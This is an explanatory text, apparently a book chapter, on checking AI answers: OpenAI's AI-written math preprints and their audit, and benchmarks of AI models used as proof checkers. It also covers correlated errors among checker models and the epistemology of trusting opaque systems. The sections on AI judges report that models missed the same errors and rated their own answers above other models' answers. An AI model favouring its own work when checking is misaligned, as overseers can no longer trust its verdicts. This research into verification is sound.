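Song's paper shows how later work can confirm a result without anyone rereading the original proof. OpenAI had proved that it is hard to find a grid point whose distance is within a factor of n^(1/400) of the smallest possible, where n is the number of dimensions. Song proved the same for a factor of almost n^(1/8). With 100 million dimensions, these factors are about 1.05 and almost 10. Finding a point within 1.05 times the smallest distance is at least as hard as finding one within ten times, so Song's result implies OpenAI's.

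An early audit of one result wrongly reported that a condition in the proof was the wrong way round. The result concerns games in which players try to win many rounds at once, and the condition is on the average probability of losing a further round. The manuscript writes "winning round i" as Wᵢ and "losing round i" as W̄ᵢ, with a bar over the W. When software extracted the text from the PDF, it dropped the bar, so the condition seemed to be about winning. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, which could even have had a counterexample, but that was not the formula OpenAI had written.

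Somebody found the mistake by looking at the typeset manuscript. Sienicki and Sienicki, who had contributed to that audit, don't say who. They withdrew the objection and published the reason. They had also organised the wider review project and used AI to help write their article, so their overall verdict is not independent. But the reports are public, so a mathematician who doubts the verdict can read what each reviewer checked.

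Nielsen's critique of the Connes result is another case in which a detailed objection misled people. According to 梦晨, Nielsen matched the mathematical objects to their line numbers in OpenAI's code and followed the argument for one property through about 180 lines. Nielsen also wrote two objections in Lean, and both compiled. The critique was still wrong about the conjecture. Readers should check a precise objection to an AI's proof against the original manuscript, just as they would check the proof.

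OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 6 October and withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. It is unclear who found the error. *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, quotes a spokesperson welcoming scrutiny from mathematicians. This suggests that someone outside OpenAI found the error, but doesn't establish it. OpenAI published an explanation of the gap in each withdrawn paper and revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement.

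Three of the 722 manuscripts, about 0.4%, were withdrawn. That figure counts only the fatal errors that were found quickly, so it isn't an error rate. At three hours each, the manuscripts would take one person more than a year of full-time work to read, so nobody could have examined most of them by the next day. Lean would normally have rejected a formal proof with this sign error, but none of the three withdrawn papers had a formal proof.

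Some mathematicians objected to the amount of work such a release creates for others. A group that campaigns to protect mathematics as a human pursuit said that mathematicians had not asked for it and urged them to stop working with OpenAI. Fields Medalist Terence Tao reposted the group's statement. The complaint is fair when outside readers have to do the first serious check of the manuscripts. Publishing proofs with Lean code moves much of that checking to a computer, though someone still has to read the theorem statements.

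### Making an answer easier for a person to check

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in groups, where one member has the right answer and has to convince the others. Laughlin and Adamopoulos, whose work Fok and Weld describe, call an answer demonstrable if four conditions hold. The group must share a language or set of rules, and have enough information to solve the problem. Members who couldn't solve it themselves must know enough to recognise a solution. The member with the solution must have the ability, motivation and time to show it to them. An AI system has plenty of time to write an explanation, so the limits are more likely to be the reader's time and knowledge.

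The length of each step should therefore depend on the reader. One of OpenAI's August proofs describes an optimization as "direct" without showing the calculation. An expert can fill it in but has to redo part of the work, and a less expert reader has to trust it. In the proof of Ehrhart's conjecture, even a specialist could not follow the compressed steps. Smaller steps make the proof longer, though, and a tired reader may start to skim. A summary that lists the main steps and lets the reader expand any of them may be a good compromise.

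It also helps to separate the assumptions from what follows from them. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) describes a system that does this for scientific arguments. A language model proposes the starting assumptions, which may include experimental results and known theory, and a scientist reviews them. Lean then checks that the conclusions follow. If an argument assumes that a sample melts at 80 °C, Lean can't check that, but the chemist who measured it can. The chemist can then review a short list of assumptions instead of rereading the whole argument. But the model may include an assumption nearly as strong as the conclusion, so the list has to be short enough for someone to question every item.

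Marking uncertainty is most useful when it shows the reader what to check. Phrases such as "I'm fairly confident" apply to the whole answer, which may be why they did not help the raters in Zhu and colleagues' study. Lumbroso recommends that AI agents state what they did not verify whenever they report on a finished task. A programmer who reads "I tested this on Linux but not on Windows" knows what to test next, though Lumbroso points out that the programmer still has to check whether the statement is true.

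Lumbroso also recommends that agents give reasons someone can test. Suppose an agent has to combine two versions of a file and reports that it kept the newer one. The report may be accurate, but the programmer can't tell from it whether the decision was good. If the agent adds that the older version still refers to a web address that no longer exists, the programmer can open the file and check. The reason also implies that the agent should have decided differently if the older version had no such reference. Lumbroso's evidence that this works comes mainly from three of his own projects, which he presents as illustrations. The experiments by Kim and colleagues support the general idea, since clickable sources made people more discriminating.

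Evidence is easiest to use when it is next to the claim it supports. A reader can compare a sentence with a quoted passage in a few seconds, while finding that passage in a 60-page report may take ten minutes, and many readers won't try. But an AI system that chooses the passage can leave out text that contradicts it. The reader therefore needs a link to the passage in its original context, and the surrounding text is worth reading when the claim is important.

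## Using one AI model to check another

People who lack the time or knowledge to check an AI's answer can ask another AI model to do it. This costs little and works for written proofs and advice that no ordinary program can check. Developers already use models to grade test answers, filter training data and monitor other models, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) describe in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. But the second model can be wrong too and may miss the same errors as the first.

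### Asking for a verdict

The simplest method is to show a model the question and the answer and ask whether the answer is right. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 888 AI-written proofs in advanced mathematics, which experts had graded. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but also 62.1% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 was stricter, accepting 78.9% of the valid proofs and 26.7% of the invalid ones. Approval from Opus 4.8 multiplies the odds that a proof is valid by about 1.6, and approval from GPT-5.5 by about 3. If half of the proofs are valid, 61% of those that Opus 4.8 approves are valid, compared with 75% of those that GPT-5.5 approves. The researchers deliberately chose proofs that were hard to judge, so both models would probably do better on ordinary ones.

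A model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. When Kong and colleagues also required the model's explanation to match the experts' analysis, GPT-5.5's success rate on invalid proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. If a proof fails at step 9 but the model rejects it because of a harmless omission in step 3, an author trying to repair the proof will fix step 3 and leave the real error in place.

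Being good at writing proofs only partly helps with checking them. On 31 problems that tested both skills, the models that wrote more correct proofs also rejected more invalid proofs, but they tended to reject more valid ones too. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs across the whole collection, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example about conventional omissions or notation.

### Checking every step

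A user can ask the model to judge each step of a solution instead of giving one verdict. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 80 recent olympiad and competition problems, most of which are open-ended. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions, and the researchers kept 200, with 1,860 steps in total. Mathematically trained annotators labelled every step, and other people reviewed the labels in three rounds. The work took more than 500 hours. A step counted as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or used a result without enough justification. By this strict standard, 1,080 steps (58%) were correct.

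A checker that accepted every step would be right 58% of the time without reading anything. To avoid rewarding this, the main score is

2ab / (a + b)

where a is the share of correct steps that the checker accepts and b is the share of incorrect steps that it rejects. Accepting everything makes b zero, so the score is zero, while tossing a coin scores 50%. Of the 29 models tested, GPT-5 did best, with 85.8%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 60.4% and Llama-3.3-70B only 18.4%. Llama's published results imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and 90% of the incorrect ones, so its approval meant almost nothing. The weaker checkers generally failed in this way, by accepting nearly everything.

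Pandit and colleagues also had the three models that wrote the solutions check their own work. On nearly every problem, the share of steps a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. They take this as a sign that checking a solution is easier than producing it, but the comparison is easy to pass. Suppose six of a solution's ten steps are right. A model that accepts all ten judges six correctly, which equals the share it wrote correctly. To do better, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. The models did this, which is encouraging, but the result shows little about how many errors they missed.

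Extra thinking time helped. The open model gpt-oss-120b improved from 61.5% at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6% at its highest. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements by a smaller model hardly helped.

### Isolating the possible errors

A long proof is hard to check partly because a late step may misuse something from many pages earlier. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof as separate blocks, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. A model then checks each block. In one solution, an early result said that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later block used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second, and the mistake is easy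 to see once the two statements are side by side.

On Hard2Verify, eight runs of this method together found around 90% of the wrong steps. Asking a model directly eight times found about as many but raised more false alarms. Errors in research papers were much harder to find. Across 100 papers, eight runs missed roughly 40% of the 109 errors that the papers' own authors had later disclosed.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) reports newer results on Hard2Verify. In its method, OSVerify, a model looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in its parts. A separate check then decides whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The idea is that judging a specific objection is easier than finding one.

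| Method, using gpt-oss-120b | Invalid Hard2Verify solutions rejected | Invalid research-level proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Voting among 16 overall verdicts | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained second check | 83.2% | 62.3% |
| OSVerify applied to Barkallah and colleagues' blocks | 94.4% | – |

The researchers set each method's threshold so that it rejected at most 5% of the valid solutions. Approval by the method in the last row therefore multiplies the odds that a competition solution is valid by about 17, compared with 3 for voting. For research-level proofs, approval by the basic version of OSVerify multiplies the odds by only about 2.3. The researchers set the thresholds using the test solutions themselves, which makes all the methods look somewhat better than they are. But they deliberately chose fairly weak models, so current ones may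 do better.

With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. Human experts confirmed these mistakes, which OpenAI's own models had missed. The papers' main conclusions still held after the corrections.

### Arguing before a judge

In a debate, one model defends an answer and another attacks it in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems. They hoped the argument would narrow to a point the judge could settle, even if the judge could not have checked the whole answer.

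An error from Hard2Verify shows how this could work. A solution claimed that, apart from r = 1, every solution of

rᵏ + rᵏ⁻¹ + … + r − k = 0

has an absolute value below 1. An opponent can object that when k = 2 the equation is r² + r − 2 = 0, and that r = −2 solves it. The judge only has to calculate 4 − 2 − 2 = 0. If neither model notices the mistake, though, the judge never hears about it. A judge may also side with the model that argues better, much as people in the prover–verifier experiments became worse at spotting errors in deliberately misleading solutions.

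*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a related procedure on Hard2Verify. Several models separately list the errors they see, then argue about them in front of a moderator with no access to the problem or the solution. The models do not have fixed sides, so the procedure is closer to a jury's discussion than to a debate.

| Checker | Hard2Verify score |
|---|---|
| Best single copy of gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% |
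| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7% |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, after discussion | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.4 and four other models, after discussion | 84.4% |

The three copies of gpt-oss-120b beat Opus 4.6 at about a sixth of the cost. But most of the benefit seems to come from reading the solution several times rather than from the discussion. Combining every error that any model reported did better than discussion in two of the six panels and worse in four. Majority voting did much worse than either, because the models seldom flagged the same step. The test scored only which steps the models flagged, so it didn't measure whether discussion improved their explanations.

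### Asking again and comparing the answers

Another way to check an answer is to ask the same question many times, or ask several models, and see whether the answers agree. This works well when mistakes are random, such as slips in a long calculation, because the wrong answers will differ while the right ones match. It fails when a faulty assumption leads to the same wrong answer every time. Suppose a shop cuts the price of a $100 jacket by 20% and then raises it by 20%. The new price is $96, but a model that treats the changes as cancelling out will keep answering $100.

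*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows how often a model must repeat an answer before the answer can be taken as right. Let p be the probability that the model gives the right answer, and suppose that no single wrong answer has a probability above (1 − p)/L. In the long run, a wrong answer can then come up at most 1/L of the time, so an answer that comes up more often, such as more than half the time when L is 2, must be right. If L is 1, one wrong answer can account for all the mistakes, so even complete agreement doesn't show that the answer is right. On questions where the most common answer was wrong, L was typically between 1.33 and 1.5, so agreement would have to exceed 67–75%. A user with a new question doesn't know L, so these figures are only a rough guide.

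Agreement between different models is also more informative on some subjects than on others. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models almost never agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to a competition maths problem. On graduate-level science questions, it did so 3% of the time, and its unanimous answers were right only about 77% of the time. The models seem to share some misconceptions about science.

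Giving models more information can increase their agreement on wrong answers as well as right ones. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) describes a test of 34 models on radiology questions. When the models could look up information and reason about it in several stages, agreement rose on 95 questions (56%) where the majority was right and on 11 (7%) where it was wrong.

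### When checkers miss the same errors

Suppose two checkers each accept 10% of wrong answers, and a user relies on an answer only if both accept it. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of wrong answers. If they always make the same mistakes, both will accept 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. Gorbett and colleagues give the general formula:

P(both accept a wrong answer) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

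Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the checkers accept wrong answers, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if they always coincide. If both rates are 10%, the probability that both checkers accept a wrong answer is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation | Wrong answers that both accept | Chance that the second checker accepts a wrong answer the first accepted |
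|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 33% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 42% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% |

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge true and false statements. When the judgements were read from the models' internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. For the models' written answers, the average correlation was 0.25. At these correlations, a second checker still removes most of the errors that get past the first, but far fewer than the 90% it would remove if the checkers' errors were independent.

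Choosing a checker from a different family made little difference. Pairs from different families both accepted 8.9% of false statements, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family, and another way of reading the internal activity slightly reversed the order. The checkers' accuracy matters more. In the example above, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint error rate from 4.2% to 3.3%, while halving each checker's error rate with the correlation still at 0.36 reduces it to 2.0%.

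More accurate models may share more of their remaining errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers.

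Adding more checkers has the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent judges. Switching to another kind of AI judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialized scoring model, though the paper's data could not show why.

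Nie and colleagues report that OSVerify found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, after human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed it. If each round had an independent 40% chance of missing the mistake, all 12 would miss it only about once in 60,000 times. The rounds were probably far from independent, and a thirteenth of the same kind might have missed it too.

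Users can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model separately about two opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models label both claims true, they certainly share an error. But if both label only the false claim true, their answers are consistent and the test doesn't detect the error.

### Models judging their own answers

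A model that checks its own answer is likely to repeat whatever misunderstanding produced it, and may also favour its own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, including their own. Every model ranked its own answers higher than outside models did. Hiding which model wrote each answer seems to do little to prevent this, since the effect was about 8% smaller when the judges could see the names.

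*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) warns that poor judgement can look like favouritism. A model that cannot solve a hard problem may prefer its own wrong answer because it fails to detect the error. To test for a real preference, researchers should check whether it rates a wrong answer from another model of similar ability just as highly. In Hard2Verify, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in other models' solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors were probably harder to spot.

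Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as right, whether or not it prefers its own work. The cause of the mistake therefore matters less to someone who only wants to know whether to accept the answer.

### The Ramanujan Challenge

Sometimes a user can compare a model's verdict with other kinds of evidence. In July 2026, a group at the Technion in Israel published ten research problems about formulas for constants such as π. The group had unpublished proofs for eight, and the other two were open conjectures. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes the 228 submissions, which contained 4,802 pages of written proofs and over a million lines of code.

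Computer checks can be ranked by how much trust each deserves. Numerical checks, which calculate both sides of a formula to many decimal places, are the weakest, because two different numbers can agree to that many places. For example, e^(π√163) differs from a whole number by less than a trillionth, so a check to 11 decimal places would wrongly confirm that it is a whole number. Symbolic checks, in which a program uses the rules of algebra to turn one side into the other, come next. These cover every decimal place, but the program may apply a rule where it doesn't hold, such as simplifying √(x²) to x when x is negative. Formal checks, such as those done in Lean, are the strongest.

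Among the submissions with code, only 6% of those that relied on numerical checks had a correct written proof, compared with 52% for symbolic checks and 38% for formal ones. The participants chose their own tools, so these figures may reflect their skill as much as the checks. A written proof can also be wrong even if the formula is true.

The organisers tested AI evaluation by comparing it with the verdicts of human reviewers rather than with the stronger computer checks. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna graded the written proofs and the code as correct, partial or seriously flawed, then graded them again using AI-written summaries and the results of running the code.

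| | Without the extra material | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with reviewers on written proofs | 66.2% | 63.3% |
| Agreement with reviewers on code | 54.2% | 63.3% |
| Correct written proofs graded as correct | 71.6% | 64.2% |
| Other written proofs graded as correct | about 12% | about 8% |

The first result for code is poor, since a grader that always answered "partial" would also have agreed with the reviewers 54.2% of the time. For written proofs, agreement fell with the extra material, but a grade of "correct" became more informative. It made the odds that the reviewers also considered the proof correct about 8 times as high, compared with about 6 times without the material. Overall agreement is therefore a poor guide for someone who mainly wants to avoid accepting a wrong proof.

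The human verdicts are an imperfect standard. Only one person reviewed each part of a submission, and the reviewers used AI summaries and OpenAI's Codex. If these tools influenced the reviewers and the graders in the same way, the agreement figures are too high.

### Is a model's approval verification?

Someone could treat a second model's approval of an answer as verification, or as one more claim that the answer is right.

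A model's verdict on another model's answer is arguably testimony, because the user has only the model's word for it. A proof checker applies fixed rules that anyone can inspect and run again, while a model's verdict depends on judgement that the user usually cannot examine. The model may be right for the wrong reasons, and error rates measured on competition problems may not hold for a new kind of question. Barkallah and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives up the guarantee of a formal proof to cover more mathematics. The "agent-reviewed" label on OpenAI's ten Lean proofs gave readers no independent reason to accept the statements.

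The argument for calling a model's check verification is that the model has examined the answer, unlike someone who only vouches for its author. Human referees also make mistakes, and most readers of a journal take their word without repeating their work. If a check counts as testimony whenever other people don't repeat it, almost every check is testimony to everyone except the person who did it. On this view, the checker's error rate matters most, and researchers can measure it for models as well as for people.

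The second argument seems right about what the model did, and the first about what the user receives. Calling an answer "verified by GPT-5.5" is accurate if GPT-5.5 checked it and the label specifies what was checked. The user still has to trust GPT-5.5 on that kind of question, and has more reason to if someone has measured how often it accepts wrong answers to similar questions.

A rejection can come with evidence that the user can check. In the debate example, the objection that r = −2 solves r² + r − 2 = 0 is a certificate that the step is wrong, so the user doesn't have to trust the model that raised it. An approval usually comes with no such evidence, because a report of no errors looks the same whether the model missed an error or there were none to find.

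## Relying on an answer that cannot be checked

Sometimes nobody can check the answer itself before relying on it. An engineer may have to use a simulation of how a flood would spread through a town to decide where to build a wall before any such flood happens. The engineer can still check how well the simulation performed on past floods. Similarly, once the balloon thermometer had left the ground, the only evidence for its readings was its earlier comparison with a reference instrument.

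### Opaque processes

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if the person does not know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. It is essentially opaque if human limits prevent the person from ever knowing all of this. A short program is opaque to someone who hasn't read it, but they can read it. A simulation with a trillion steps is essentially opaque, since following it at one step a second would take more than 31,000 years.

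In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) treat the steps of a computation as the steps of an argument for its result. To follow the argument, a person needs access to every step and enough time to check the ones they don't already understand. A machine-code program that prints "hello world", for example, isn't opaque to someone who knows how the processor works.

If people had to follow every step to justifiably believe a result, nobody could justifiably believe most results of scientific computing. Durán and Formanek discuss Julian Newman's reply that opacity comes from poor engineering, and that software built from well-designed modules would avoid it. They answer that good engineering also hides information on purpose. A programmer who uses a sorting function isn't supposed to need to know what happens inside it. They propose dropping the requirement to follow the steps.

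### Computational reliabilism

In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. He later compared such a process to a good espresso machine, which makes it more likely the next cup will be good. Durán and Formanek apply this idea to computer simulations and call it computational reliabilism. On their view, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, even though they cannot follow the steps that produced it.

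Goldman's theory doesn't require the believer to know that the process is reliable. This is little help to the engineer, who has to decide whether to use this simulation. Durán and Formanek therefore require researchers to give reasons for trusting the methods that showed the simulation to be reliable. Each reason may need another to support it, and they admit they cannot say where the chain ends.

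They name four sources of evidence. In simulation, verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation tests whether its results match measurements. Robustness analysis compares different models to see which results they share. The history of a technique shows where it has worked or failed. Experts judge whether the assumptions and results are plausible.

Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy illustrate robustness analysis. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the country into areas and modelled travel between them. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. In the area-based simulation, 5–10% more of the population fell ill because it treated people within an area as mixing evenly. The comparison therefore supports the predicted timing better than the predicted size. But both simulations started from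 the same initial conditions, so their agreement is not evidence that those conditions were right.

Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger evidence than expert opinion, but accept that experts matter more in climate science, where data for validation are scarce. Their position is realistic, but it means people often have to rely on weaker evidence when they are least able to check an answer.

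### From simulations to machine learning

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to algorithms in general, especially those that learn from data. It holds that an output is justified if and only if it comes from a reliable algorithm. People establish an algorithm's reliability through three types of "reliability indicators". Technical indicators include error rates and the quality of the data. Scientific indicators show whether the algorithm uses sound concepts and fits established knowledge. Social indicators include debate among researchers and attempts to replicate results.

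Durán treats reliability as a propensity to give true outputs, and a good record as only evidence of that propensity. A fair coin can land heads five times in a row and still be just as likely to land tails as heads on the next toss.

Durán's main example is an image classifier that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell "criminals" from "non-criminals" by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photos, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The classifier scored 0.954 on a measure of how well it ranked one group above the other, which Durán reads as about 95% accuracy. He argues that this score gives no justification for believing that someone is a criminal, because the categories had no connection to what researchers know about crime.

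The conclusion is right, but the example doesn't show that a good record is worthless, because this record covered only one collection of photos. About 40% of the people in the photos had convictions or were wanted for crimes. Suppose the classifier is right about 95% of the people in that group and 95% of everyone else. Then roughly 93% of the people it labelled "criminal" in the photos would belong to the group. In a town where only 1% of people belong to it, the figure would drop to about 16%. We have reason to expect even worse from what we know about crime and faces, since the classifier may have learned some peculiarity of the photos.

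### Which cases does the record cover?

Durán and Formanek concede that a method with a good history in one domain may fail in another, and Durán later describes some systems as only locally reliable. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some reported successes in the United States, though journalists found that IBM had exaggerated many of its claims. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to local doctors' best judgement. An American hospital's experience was therefore a poor guide to how doctors elsewhere would judge Watson, though their disagreement doesn't prove that it was wrong.

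Even within one country, a system's record may measure something other than what the user needs to know. Durán describes a model that predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk. The prediction fitted the data because these patients had received more care. But a hospital that used it to send them home would take away the care that had kept their risk low.

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot in Portuguese about a child's dose of a medicine. The parent could judge the answer by the chatbot's error rate on all questions, on medical questions, or on questions in Portuguese about children's doses, and these rates may differ. Reliabilism doesn't determine which one to use, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem. The narrowest class is usually the most relevant, but it also contains the fewest tested cases, so the parent has to balance relevance against the amount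 of evidence.

Durán also leaves open how to weigh conflicting indicators, such as when a model has an excellent error rate but experts find its assumptions implausible. The theory lists evidence to look for, but people still have to judge how much that evidence supports a given answer.

### Who can answer for an opaque system?

Koskinen (2023) objects in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that reliability is not enough for science. Scientists cannot repeat all of their colleagues' work, so they have to trust them to be honest and careful, and this kind of trust is possible only between people who can take responsibility. Instruments are usually compatible with this trust because someone understands how they work and can take responsibility for them. Nobody can do the same for an essentially opaque AI system, because nobody fully understands how it reaches its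 results. Koskinen accepts that Durán and Formanek describe scientific practice well, but argues that their theory covers only reliance, not trust.

A printed sticker can make image classifiers label almost any scene as a toaster. Its designers could only partly explain why it worked. Someone responsible for a classifier might not have known to warn users about such a weakness.

One reply is that people can be accountable for testing a system without understanding how it works. The makers of a thermometer can be accountable for comparing it honestly with a reference instrument, even if they know little about the physics of the sensor. But Koskinen also points out that instruments can have value judgements built in. A tumour detector, for example, may miss more tumours in order to raise fewer false alarms. A hospital can take informed responsibility for such a trade-off only if someone has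 thought to measure it, in this case by measuring both error rates. Her argument therefore identifies a real gap in accountability, but doesn't show that scientists are unjustified in believing the results of a well-tested system.

### The cycle of trust

Developers of automated theorem provers have a practical procedure for building a prover's track record. Geoff Sutcliffe, who maintains TPTP, a library of test problems for such provers, calls it the cycle of trust. In his slide *Trustworthy AI*, an untrusted system produces an untrusted solution, which goes through three checks. The first compares the solution with expectations, so a prover fails if it claims to have proved a statement already known to be false. The second checks that the solution is properly written, and the third checks its logic. Each result adds evidence for or against the system, and enough positive evidence leads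 people to trust it.

TPTP's *The Empirical Process of Building Trust* describes a process in which a trusted system's solutions go back through the same checks, so the system can also lose trust. *Proof Verification with GDV and LambdaPi* (Sutcliffe, Blanqui and Burel, 2025) gives an example of such checking. A prover finds a proof, a program called GDV verifies it, and the proof assistant Lambdapi checks GDV's evidence.

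The verifier needs a track record too. According to TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier*, a verifier may use another prover to confirm each step. The verifier will miss faults if that prover accepts false steps, and will report faults that don't exist if the prover can't prove true ones. The slide therefore recommends a weak prover that handles only small steps. Provers can also check one another, but they could all be wrong, and the slide says only empirical testing offers a way out of this "cycle of doubt".

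Past passes are evidence of future reliability only if the new problems resemble the ones in the record. A prover that has passed thousands of geometry tests may still have a bug in its arithmetic code. The system also has to stay the same. *Reconstructing SMT Proofs in Lambdapi* (Coltellacci, 2025) discusses SMT solvers, which decide whether logical formulas about numbers and other objects can be true. These solvers are widely used, but their annual competition still finds cases where they disagree, so at least one must be wrong. Proving a solver correct would largely prevent further changes to it, because any later improvement could invalidate the proof. An update also weakens an empirical record, though usually not as completely.

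A language model's track record covers only questions whose answers someone could check, and these may be easier than the questions where a user can't check the answer and has only the record to rely on. For instance, a model may have an excellent record on legal questions that courts have settled, but lawyers often need advice on unsettled ones. A prover can avoid this problem by supplying a proof with each solution, which lets its developers check the same kind of output that users will later rely on.

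### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a system has made no errors in n cases, chosen at random from the kind of question the user will ask. If its true error rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a system makes no errors in n cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/n. For 300 cases, this is about 1%. A system with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of getting through all 300 without an error.

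| Representative cases | Errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The 1% figure is an upper bound, and the system may make no errors at all. But 300 cases are too few to show that its error rate is as low as one in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 cases without an error. Someone who needs a very low error rate may therefore be unable to establish it from the system's record alone.

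The bound also applies only to the mixture of cases in the sample. If 270 of the 300 cases were routine and 30 were rare emergencies, the bound for emergencies is 9.5%. Someone who relies on the system only in emergencies has much weaker evidence than the overall bound suggests.

Choosing a system after seeing the test results also weakens the evidence. Suppose a buyer tests 20 systems on 300 cases each, and every system has a true error rate of 1%. The chance that at least one makes no errors in the test is about 63%. A buyer who picks that system and ignores the other 19 may think it is exceptional when it was only lucky. Testing the chosen system again on new cases solves this problem.

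Finally, someone has to know which of the 300 answers were right. If the checker accepts 62% of wrong answers, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on deliberately difficult proofs, it catches only 38% of the errors. Even if it never rejects a right answer, 300 passes give an upper bound on the error rate of about 2.6% instead of 1%.

### When something changes

A model can have a good average even if its performance differs greatly between questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that people find simple, asks a model each question several times and also asks close variants. The usual way to report a model's best performance is to count a question as solved if at least one of several attempts succeeds. This benchmark also reports how often every attempt succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, at least one of four will succeed 99.99% of the time, but all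 four will succeed only about 66% of the time.

Variants make the test stricter still. If errors were independent and each try had a 97% chance of success, a model would succeed on all four tries at each of two variants only about 78% of the time. But errors may cluster instead. A model that always got 97% of the questions and their variants right, and always failed the rest, would have the same single-try accuracy but pass the strict test on 97% of the questions. Users cannot tell from a single-try score which of these models they have, and *Humanity's First Exam* notes that few benchmarks for leading models measure consistency explicitly.

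One correct answer may therefore be weak evidence that the model will answer a slightly different question correctly. Someone who asks a single question can still use the single-try accuracy as a rough estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct, if their question resembles those in the test. A company that sends a model thousands of similar requests a day needs to know how often each kind of request fails, which a single overall score cannot show.

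A new version of a model can make inferences from past answers unreliable, even if it is better on average. Suppose the old version answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one 970. The new version might have fixed 40 errors and introduced 20, leaving anyone who relied on the old version for those 20 questions worse off. Users who keep a set of test questions can run them again after each update. But if the developer has trained the model on those questions, its accuracy on them is no longer a good guide to its accuracy on new ones.

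A change of user can have the same effect. A pharmacist testing a chatbot may type a drug's generic name, the exact dose and the patient's weight, while a patient may misspell a brand name and leave out the weight. The pharmacist's tests don't cover the patient's questions, even though the model is the same.

### When to defer to a system

Even if a record applies, people still have to decide how much weight to give their own opinions. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, starts with a strong argument for giving them none. If a system is more accurate than its user, the user will usually be right more often by adopting its answer than by combining it with their own judgement. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the system is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the system is right about 83% of the time, so a doctor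 who overrules it without a special reason will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one.

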